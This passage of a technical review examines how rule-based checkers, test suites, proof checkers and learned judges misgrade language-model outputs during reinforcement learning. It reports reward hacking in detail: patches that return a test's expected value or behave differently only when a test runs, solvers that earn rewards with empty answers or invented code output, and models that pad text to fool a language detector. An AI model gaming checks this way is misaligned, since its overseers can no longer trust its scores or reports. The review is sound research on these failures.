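Rewarding tool calls only when the answer is correct doesn't solve the problem either. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) added a bonus of 0.1 when a model both used an image-zoom tool and answered correctly. The model then called the tool much more often, both on questions it got wrong without the tool and on those it could already answer. Other methods discourage excess calls, such as OTC-PO, whose penalty *MATCH* (2026) lists among recent rewards for tool use. But the number of calls doesn't show which ones were necessary.

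### When the form is what the user asked for

Some instructions are about form, so a program can check whether a response follows them. IFEval, a standard benchmark for such instructions, has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, including word counts and required keywords. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 types and tests whether models can follow kinds of constraint they haven't practised. Most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints. A high score on familiar constraints may therefore reflect practice more than a general ability to follow instructions.

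IFBench's checking functions can't detect whether meeting a constraint makes the answer worse, so a developer looking for this trade-off has to grade the content as well. Many of the constraints that users set can't be verified by code. For constraints like these, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses FollowBench, which relies on a strong language model as the judge. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* acknowledges that its own constraints, which a program can check, sometimes seem contrived.

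### Reading a rising score

A rising reward shows that the model passes the check more often, but it doesn't show that the model has improved at the task, even when the check tests more than surface features. In ToolRL, models that first learned by imitation earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning than models that skipped this stage, but did worse on the benchmarks.

A rising benchmark score is stronger evidence because it at least means more correct answers, but the reason for the rise may still be trivial. Shao and colleagues made the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python", and its MATH-500 score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, a larger gain than 300 updates with the format reward produced. The team's post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt of irrelevant text raised the score by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu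 argue that anyone claiming improved reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats the original model prompted with a few worked examples, a baseline that requires no training.

The choice of model matters as much as the prompt. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model. When Shao and colleagues tried TTRL's majority-vote training on model families other than Qwen, it often produced no gain. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing several families on problems newer than the models, and using format rewards and random rewards as baselines.

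A format-only baseline can change how a result looks. Xin and colleagues' 7B Qwen model gained 16.4 points with true answers but 15.0 with the format reward alone, so the true answers added only 1.4. Their Llama model gained 20.0 points with true answers and 11.7 with the format reward, a difference of 8.3 points.

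## How often do rules and learned judges get correctness wrong?

Rewarding true answers requires a verifier that can recognise them. In the comparisons above, an answer counted as true if a program accepted it as matching the key, and such programs make mistakes. The mistakes vary with the kind of check, and some checks wrongly reject answers far more often than they wrongly accept them.

### What a pass is worth

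If a solver usually fails, many of the answers that pass a fairly accurate check can still be wrong. When a solver is right on 10% of its attempts, and a check passes every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones, 9 of every 19 answers that pass, or 47%, are wrong.

If the solver is right with probability p, and the check has a false positive rate f and a false negative rate m, the share of passes that are wrong is

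(1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + p(1 − m)]

Researchers often report precision and recall instead of these error rates. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the check accepts, or 1 − m. The check in the example has a recall of 100% and a precision of 53%. If the solver were right on 90% of its attempts, the same check would have a precision of 99%. Precision therefore depends on the solver as well as the check, and it can fall sharply when the same check is applied to a weaker solver or harder problems.

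### Right answers that don't match

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used programs that compare a final answer with a key. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o label each response by comparing its answer with the key. Two people labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, including some on general science, and agreed closely with GPT-4o. The table shows each program's recall on responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model.

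| Program | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average, mathematics | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, with precision of at least 0.99 on every mathematics dataset and at least 0.98 on general science. But they rejected between 7% and 14% of the right answers in mathematics and about half or more in science.

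The imbalance comes from how matching works. A key gives one way of writing an answer, but a solver can write it in many others, and the program rejects any that the rule writers didn't anticipate. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the key is π/4 and the solver answers 45°, which is the same angle. In another, the key is the symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the solver writes out the formula n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. A wrong answer passes only if the program reduces it to the same form as the key, which rarely happens by accident. VERL's program, which mostly compares strings, had lower recall on every dataset than the other two, which can interpret mathematical notation.

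The false negative rate also depends on the solver. Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face program had lower recall on answers from stronger solvers. They suggest this is because only strong solvers can solve the more complex problems, whose answers are harder to match. A rule that works well at the start of training may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers as the solver improves.

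Small choices in a checker's settings also affect how often it is wrong. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their value and tested four checkers on them, counting only the kinds of rewriting that each checker claims to handle. The checkers accepted 95.2%, 87.3%, 79.9% and 53.8%. The last two were the same Hugging Face library with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. The checker that accepted 95.2% was a simple program that tidies up strings before comparing them.

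With the library's default settings, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of such failures in Xin's audit. People had previously blamed them on the difficulty of interpreting LaTeX. The checker that accepted 87.3% of the rewritten answers failed on the rest only because it crashed or couldn't interpret them, so it needs a different repair.

Both settings of the Hugging Face library had lower recall in Xin's audit than the 0.93 that Huang and colleagues measured for it in mathematics. The two results don't conflict, because Xin's audit doesn't weight rewrites by how often solvers produce them, and a real solver may seldom end its answer with a stray line break. Real responses can still produce many false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that the team behind TinyV, a small model that rechecks rejected answers, found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were right.

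Answer matching can also accept wrong answers, especially if it allows a tolerance. The checker in Xin's audit that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 accepted 16.0% of off-by-one answers overall, but its errors were predictable from the size of the key. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the key was 10,000 or more, and none when the key was smaller.

The high precision in Huang and colleagues' study also depends on the answer key being right, but keys can contain many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample from a dataset for turning questions into database queries.

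### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Tests avoid the problem of notation because they run a program instead of comparing its text with a reference, so correct programs can pass however they are written. But a test suite covers only a few of the possible inputs, and a program that fails on all the others can still pass, which makes false positives the typical error.

Gupta and Joshi report that models' scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, fell by up to 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. Larger test suites can also misjudge programs. MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended set rejected, but on inspection only about half of such programs were wrong.

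The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are closer to professional work. A model receives a bug report from a real software project and must write a patch, which is checked with tests from the project's own fix. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 tasks without solving the problem. The models saw the bug report, the tests that the fix should make pass, and up to 30 lines of the real fix, which they were supposed to avoid. For each patch that passed, a program ran the patch and the real fix on the same inputs to look for differences.

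| Model writing the patches | Tasks where a passing patch behaved differently from the real fix | Tasks where it differed on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the real fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

One patch simply returned the value that the test expected. Another detected that a test was running and behaved differently only then.

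Gupta and Joshi's survey reports 28.5% for this benchmark, based on an earlier version of the study in which 14 of the 49 tasks seemed to accept a wrong patch. Rajan later found that on three of those tasks the only passing patches were the real fix, which leaves 11 tasks, or 22.4%. The corrected figure is still limited because all 49 tasks come from two projects, and because a patch that behaves differently from the real fix may be a valid alternative. The last column is the stricter measure because the bug report describes the case on which the patches differ.

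The large gap between the two Claude models shows that the rate depends on which model is looking for weaknesses as well as on the tests. The rate also reflects what a model can get past the tests when it tries to, not what happens in ordinary use. Rajan studied ordinary use too, in patches that had passed their tests and gone into the training data of an open coding model. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case in the task description, but a language model judged only 6.9% to be wrong. The share judged wrong was 2.3% in a dataset from NVIDIA and 0.9% among passing patches by leading models on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark. No person checked these verdicts, and the search could have missed errors. Still, the tests seem to accept wrong programs much less often when the solver isn't looking for ways around them, though reinforcement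 learning can push a solver towards doing so.

### Tests that demand too much

Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests imported a function, get_annotation, that wasn't in the task description, so a correct patch that used another name failed. In another 18.8% of the reviewed tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

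OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, which made unfair tests more likely in the sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the 500 tasks would be faulty. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the intended replacement, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were a smaller part of the problem there. This was the fault engineers chose most often in 9.4% of all tasks, and an automated review chose it in 4.1%.

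These tests reject correct programs for much the same reason that answer matching rejects "45°". They check for a detail of one solution, such as a function's name, that the task doesn't specify. Tests written by models often reject correct programs too. Rajan had a model write tests to catch the wrong patches, and of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the real fix. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects depends more on what it tests and who wrote it than on the family it belongs to.

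### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement and comes from its kernel, the core program that checks proofs. The kernel needs no answer key or sample of test inputs, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the reliability of the model that wrote the proof.

This matters most when nobody knows the answer in advance. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported that week in *Computational Complexity*. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The hypothesis is that any method for solving it needs time that grows exponentially with n, the number of variables. The model found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), according to Aaronson (2026), which is slower than exponential growth.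 Many results in computer science had depended on the assumption that no such algorithm existed. A comparison with accepted answers would have marked the model wrong, but Lean could verify the result.

Someone still has to read the formal statement. Szeider did so in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean version correctly states the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the running time than the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound is enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm just searches through every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. The theorem is true, but it doesn't make 3-SAT easier to solve in practice, and the kernel can't prevent a reader from thinking it does.

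Most formal statements get much less scrutiny. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems, some in several versions. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. These totals aren't error rates, because versions of a collection share many problems, and half of the 398 came from one collection that introduced axioms, which a solver could simply cite.

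Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so the rule (a − b) + b = a fails when a is 2 and b is 3, since the left side equals 3. A translator who uses natural numbers where the problem means integers can turn a true claim into a false one without warning. Other statements contain assumptions that contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a solver can prove such a statement without doing the intended mathematics.

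An error in a formal statement can make a problem impossible to solve or too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. When a formal statement is weaker than the intended one, a solver can get credit for an easier problem. An AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody noticed that this version was weaker than Erdős had intended until the system found a trivial proof.

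Translating answers into formal statements is especially risky when a model does it automatically. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that does this and then tries to prove the statements. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six or seven of the answers it accepted was wrong, even though a proof checker had approved the proof. Models can help find bad translations, but they raise many false alarms. On Ammanamanchi and colleagues' 92 test problems, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right.

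The software around the kernel can fail as well. A bug in older versions of Lean let a proof appear successful when the kernel hadn't checked it properly, and at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

### How accurate are learned judges?

A learned judge can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without a rule for converting between them, but it makes mistakes that a rule wouldn't. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. At the language model's error rates, 78% of accepted answers would be wrong for a solver that is right 10% of the time, but only 4% for one that is right 90% of the time.

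Huang and colleagues' judges did much better on their full set of mathematics responses. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, had a precision of at least 0.98 on every dataset. But many of those answers were easy to judge, and most were right. The researchers also tested the judges only on the answers that the Hugging Face program had rejected. On the Skywork dataset, random guessing had a precision of 0.18 in this test, so about 18% of the rejected answers were right. A judge with 1.5 billion parameters reached 0.57, which means that 43% of the answers it accepted were wrong, although these figures imply that it accepted only about 8% of the wrong answers. This is an example of the base-rate problem, because most of the answers that a rule rejects are wrong, and if a judge is given only those, even a modest false positive rate means that many of the answers it accepts are wrong.

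The best judge in this harder test was general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for the task. It averaged a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86 over the four datasets, so task-specific training helps a small model a lot.

Learned judges tend to accept too much. In Rajan's study, a model judged whether new tests would catch incorrect patches. Its "yes" verdicts were right in 31 of the 61 cases that could be checked by running the test. It also judged that the new tests had fixed seven of eight faulty tasks, but running them confirmed only one. Judges that score answers against a list of criteria show the same tendency. Using a panel of stronger models as the reference, Gupta and Joshi found that a weak judge of science answers wrongly credited 19.8% of the criteria that an answer hadn't met and wrongly denied 4.4% of those it had.

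This tendency has exceptions. Gupta and Joshi also cite a reward model for mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were produced by artificial corruption, so they may be easier to spot than a solver's real mistakes.

Taking a vote among several judges helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Votes from nine leading models carried about as much information as votes from two independent ones. A judge without a reference answer can also become less accurate as the solver improves. In one study, the share of wrong solutions that such a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the solutions became stronger, presumably because stronger models make more plausible mistakes.

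### Answers with nothing in them

Learned judges sometimes accept an output that contains no answer, only a scrap of text that happens to push them towards a favorable verdict. A program that compares the output with a key will reject it, however crude the comparison. Gupta and Joshi report that, on average over a set of such outputs, OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0% and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, while two open models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, accepted 66.8% and 80.6%.

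Huang and colleagues tested a range of judges with 13 types of fake answer on 471 problems. Generative judges, which here reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, were generally much easier to fool than discriminative ones. One type of fake answer fooled a small Qwen mathematics model 77.9% of the time. General-verifier, the best performer in the earlier accuracy test, accepted up to 28.5% of the fake answers of a given type. The discriminative judge xVerify was slightly less accurate overall, but in the main results no type fooled its 3-billion-parameter version more than 1.1% of the time. The half-billion-parameter version was just as hard to fool, so size doesn't explain the difference.

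Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why misleading inputs fool generative judges more easily than discriminative ones. A generative judge writes out its reasoning, which a misleading input can steer, while a discriminative judge doesn't. Training a model only to separate right from wrong answers may also teach it to ignore irrelevant text. The researchers didn't test these explanations separately.

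Larger models usually accepted fewer fake answers, but not always. The general Qwen model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of them on average, while the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%. Training a judge to be more accurate can also make it accept more fake answers. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to verify answers raised its average precision on the rejected answers from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but it also raised the false positive rate on one type of fake answer from 21.7% to 35.0%.

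The same judge failed badly when it supplied the reward. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen solver with a rule-based check and used the judge to reconsider whatever the rule rejected. They also had GPT-4o grade samples of the solver's answers during training, without using those grades as rewards. For about 450 updates, the reward and GPT-4o's grades agreed closely. Then the reward surged, GPT-4o's grades fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The solver had discovered that it could earn the reward with answers that had no content. (GPT-4o can be fooled by such answers too, but not often enough to hide the failure here.)

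The solver's best average score before the collapse was 55.6%, against 55.0% with the rule alone. It reached 57.3% with the untrained version of the same judge, so the trained judge was a worse source of reward even though it was more accurate on a fixed set of answers. The same thing happened in general science, where training with the more accurate judge left the solver at 35.9% on a set of graduate-level questions, slightly below its 36.4% before training, while training with the rule alone raised its score to 41.4%.

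When the team used xVerify as the judge instead, the reward never differed from GPT-4o's grades by more than 0.004. The solver was still improving at update 550, well past the point where the other run had failed, and scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME. This supports using discriminative judges, but it is a single run, and xVerify also differed from the failed judge in size and training data. The untrained DeepSeek model, a generative judge, also got through a full run without failing, even though it often accepted fake answers in the separate test. Huang and colleagues suspect that their solver wasn't strong enough to find the model's weaknesses. If so, a stronger solver might find them.

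## How do a checker's errors change what the solver learns?

Two checkers with the same error rates can have very different effects on training. If a checker makes mistakes at random, the solver can't learn to cause them, and they mostly weaken the reward signal. If the mistakes follow a pattern, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain word, the solver may learn to exploit that pattern instead of doing the task.

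### The signal that random errors leave

Let f be the false positive rate and m the false negative rate, and suppose that an error depends only on whether the solution is correct. A correct solution then earns an average reward of 1 − m, and a wrong one earns f. The difference is

J = (1 − m) − f = 1 − f − m

Statisticians call J Youden's index. A perfect checker has a J of 1.

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong solutions and rejects 30% of correct ones, so that J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the solver gets a problem right on 20 of 100 attempts. The checker accepts 14 of the 20 correct solutions and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, for an average reward of 0.22. Subtracting that average gives correct solutions an advantage of 0.70 − 0.22 = +0.48 on average, and wrong ones 0.10 − 0.22 = −0.12. A perfect checker would have given +0.8 and −0.2. The errors shrink both advantages to 60% of those values,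 but training still moves the solver toward correct solutions.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for GRPO. If p is the probability that the solver writes a wrong solution to a problem, then in the simplest case

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of learning:

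- If J is positive, wrong solutions become rarer.
- If J is zero, the checker accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often, and training has no direction.
- If J is negative, the checker accepts wrong solutions more often than correct ones, and training makes the solver worse.

The equation predicts that training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect checker, but more slowly. At a J of 0.5, it takes roughly twice as many updates. The equation also predicts no progress when p is 1, because the solver never writes a correct solution that training could reinforce.

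### Where experiments depart from the formula

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,239 Python problems and corrupting the test results at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows the average of five runs for each setting.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
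|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning well. It is less certain that noise only slows learning, because the noisier runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 updates.

J alone doesn't determine the speed either. With J at 0.3, the solver gained 3.2 points when all the errors were false negatives, but only 1.8 when they were all false positives. Part of this difference may come from σ, the spread of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. When correct solutions are rare, the rewards vary much more if the checker accepts 70% of the wrong solutions than if it rejects 70% of the correct ones. For a problem that the solver gets right 12.8% of the time, J/σ is 0.68 with the false positives and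 1.56 with the false negatives. These values assume a very large group. In groups of eight, the size Rad and colleagues used, the push towards correct solutions is only about 25% stronger with the false negatives.

Late in training, the equation implies that false negatives slow learning more than false positives do. Without false negatives, the share of wrong solutions eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time, but with them it falls only in proportion to 1/t. The finding that false positives do more harm may therefore apply mainly to solvers that usually fail.

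Many training recipes also penalise the solver for drifting from its original version. Rad and colleagues show that, with this penalty, training settles at a balance between reward and penalty that depends on J. Random errors can therefore lower the solver's final accuracy as well as slow its training. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with such a penalty, a fixed training budget and no clipping, in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

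### Why studies of noisy rewards seem to disagree

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that a solver can tolerate a lot of noise in its rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with PPO and no drift penalty. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the reward of every solution, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones earned 0. When they reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which lowers J to 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, the model failed to learn.

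Llama 3.1 8B did much worse. Its MATH-500 accuracy fell to zero when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although the resulting J of 0.4 should only have slowed learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning ability.

Another of their experiments suggests that Qwen didn't need much information from the reward. They rewarded it for phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking its answers, and accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, before declining because the model kept reasoning until it ran out of space. If rewarding phrases can raise accuracy that high, the result with 40% of rewards reversed is weak evidence of how noise affects a solver that has to learn from whether its answers are right.

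Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the short Python problems in MBPP. Each time a problem came up, they reversed the test results for the whole group of 16 programs with a fixed probability. The score, based on the share of tests passed, stayed within one point of the clean result at noise rates up to 20%, and was about two points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, for example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Heavier noise clearly lowered the best score, from 90.0% to 81.7% at 40% noise and to 59.9% at 50%. Even at 50% noise, the model scored above the 48.7% it had before training, perhaps partly because the penalty for leaving out a code block was never corrupted, so the model could still learn the format.

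The way errors are spread within a group also matters. Plesner and colleagues found that errors on individual solutions did more harm than errors covering a whole group. With 10% noise, the best score was 89.1% when they reversed the verdicts on whole groups, 86.4% when they reversed the verdicts on individual programs, and 85.4% when they reversed individual test results. The last two figures come from only two runs each, but a second model showed the same pattern. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, expected errors on individual solutions to have little effect, so they reversed the verdicts on whole questions.

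Suppose only 1 of 16 programs is correct. If all 16 verdicts are reversed together in 10% of groups, they are all right in the other 90%. The reversed groups push the solver in exactly the opposite direction, but they are outnumbered, so over many groups the net push is in the correct direction. If each verdict instead has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the checker accepts at least one of the 15 wrong programs 79% of the time. Even if the checker also accepts the correct program, that program then shares its advantage with wrong ones.

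Wrong answer keys differ from both kinds of random error. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that training on truly wrong labels lowers test accuracy by more than 9%. Earlier experiments found much smaller losses from data labelled "100% incorrect", but much of that data was correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong labels in the newer study were the model's own mistakes, and the average loss on five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

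A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time its problem comes up, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time. If the solver already tends to give that wrong answer, training can easily reinforce it. The results concern different kinds of error, so they don't contradict each other.

### Errors the solver can learn to trigger

An exploitable error is a false positive that the solver can learn to cause. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors by planting them in an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows how often a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave the right answer after training with each checker. Before training, it was right 20.6% of the time with the sampling settings used in training.

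| The checker's mistake | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

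Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the solver's score by only 3.4 points, because the solver could raise its chance of acceptance only by being right. When the checker accepted any solution containing "Certainly", the solver learned to open with that word and then usually did the arithmetic correctly. Once every solution contained the word, they all earned a reward of 1, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

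With "python", the solver wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output, rather than just adding the word to a good solution. In *Spurious Rewards*, the same habit was associated with higher accuracy for a Qwen mathematics model, but here the invented numbers were nearly always wrong. Training spread the habit to every answer, and the solver lost the ability it had started with.

To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

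C(t) = the average true advantage of the solutions that contain t

A solution's true advantage is the advantage it would get from a perfect checker. C is positive if solutions with the trigger tend to be better than the solver's other attempts at the same problem, and negative if they tend to be worse. The team trained 51 models, each with a different three-word trigger phrase. Four of the results show the pattern.

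| Trigger | Frequency before training | C | Final accuracy | What the solver learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase while adding |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in correct solutions |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the instructions |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To solve the problem without the phrase |

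A trigger that tends to appear in bad solutions is dangerous if the solver already uses it often. If the trigger is rare, solutions without it can improve and become dominant before the solver learns to exploit the error. The solver also has to find the trigger. One instruction-trained model never wrote "python" during training, so the error triggered by that word had no effect on it.

The effect of a checker's error also depends on how often the solver can exploit it. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the solver didn't exploit the error, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. This is probably because made-up output could earn only about 0.5 on average, while a correct solution always earned 1. When the checker accepted these wrong answers 80% of the time, training was much slower, and the Qwen model began to collapse before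 partly recovering.

A checker's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how much it will harm the solver. In one test, Egashira and colleagues started with a checker that accepted approximate answers both above and below the correct one, then changed it to accept them on only one side. The new checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the solver ended up less accurate. The team suspects that the one-sided error taught the solver to overestimate or underestimate.

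Patterned false negatives were far less harmful, because a solver can only gain by avoiding them. One checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. Qwen switched to Chinese and went on to learn the arithmetic. OLMo 3 instead repeated English words until the language detector no longer classified the answer as English. But if a checker rejects every answer to a certain kind of problem, the solver can't avoid the false negatives or learn from those problems.

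These are simple planted errors in an arithmetic task, but they had similar effects on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They also show why J isn't enough when the solver can exploit the checker's errors. J describes the checker's error rates on the current solutions, and those rates change as the solver learns to produce the trigger.

### Exploits that nobody planted

Solvers also find weaknesses that researchers didn't put there. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Helff and colleagues in which a solver had to find a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the rule gave the right labels. For example, if 12, 30 and 48 belong to a group and 7 and 25 do not, "multiples of 6" is a general rule, but the list "12, 30 and 48" also gives the right labels, even though it can't be applied to other numbers. Models trained with this kind of check learned to list labels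 this way, and one did so on up to 74% of hard tasks. From about update 250, the reward kept rising while the score from a stricter check levelled off. By update 500, the two were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale.

Learned judges can lead to more extreme results. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94.26% of the solver's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In another study, five of ten runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly because the solver settled on empty answers. The ten runs differed only in their random starting conditions, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

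Plesner and colleagues also replaced their tests with learned judges. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the solver's score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 87.1%, close to the 90.0% from running the tests. Each result comes from one run, and the team didn't establish how the solver was earning the smaller judge's rewards.

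A solver doesn't always learn to exploit a checker's weakness. Zhang, in another study covered by Gupta and Joshi, trained a solver with MBPP tests that some wrong programs could pass. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but held-out accuracy changed by only 0.20. The reward going to wrong programs didn't grow over 800 updates, so the solver evidently received credit for some of them without learning to write more. A gap in a test suite often concerns one unusual input to one problem, so a wrong program that passes may teach the solver nothing it can reuse elsewhere. By contrast, a judge that accepts empty answers has the same weakness on every problem.

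Two studies offer evidence on how accurate a judge must be to avoid these failures, but they measured accuracy in different ways on different tasks, so neither provides a general threshold. Lv and colleagues trained solvers on open-ended questions with judges that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. The solver trained with the 85% judge had a net win rate 4% above the one trained with the 75% judge and 25% above the one trained with the 65% judge. In the other study, cited by Gupta and Joshi, training with judges that were 81% accurate or less left the solver worse than when it started.

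### How the errors move as the solver improves

A checker's error rates can also change because the solver's outputs change, even if the checker doesn't. The learned verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers rejected only 17% against stronger solvers, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. If it accepted 95% of correct answers throughout (an invented figure), its J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12.

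A developer could easily miss this. Suppose the weaker solver is right on 20% of its attempts and the stronger one on 80%. About 57% of the answers accepted from the weaker solver would be wrong, compared with 18% from the stronger one. The verifier's acceptances would look more reliable only because the solver had improved, even though the verifier had become much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

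The same study found that false negatives were concentrated on hard problems. The verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. If it also accepted 83% of wrong answers to those hard problems, its J there would be −0.32, and training would make the solver worse at them. The study didn't report this combination, but J could be negative on some problems and still be positive overall.

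This evidence comes from comparing different solvers, not from following one through training, and the verifier had no reference answers. A verifier with an answer key may be more reliable, although Huang and colleagues found that even a rule-based checker rejected more correct answers from stronger solvers. Direct evidence of change during training comes from runs that use the solver's majority vote as the key. In one such run described by Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 updates while the reward kept rising.

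These results support updating a learned verifier during training on the solver's latest mistakes, but the update also needs labels that don't come from the solver. Gupta and Joshi compare studies that used the solver's confidence in its own answers as the reward. When a frozen copy of the model measured this confidence, the solver exploited it after about 100 updates. A version that changed along with the solver lasted for all 150 updates of the experiment, but it collapsed in longer runs by other teams. Updating it kept the reward in step with the solver but added no information about which answers were right.

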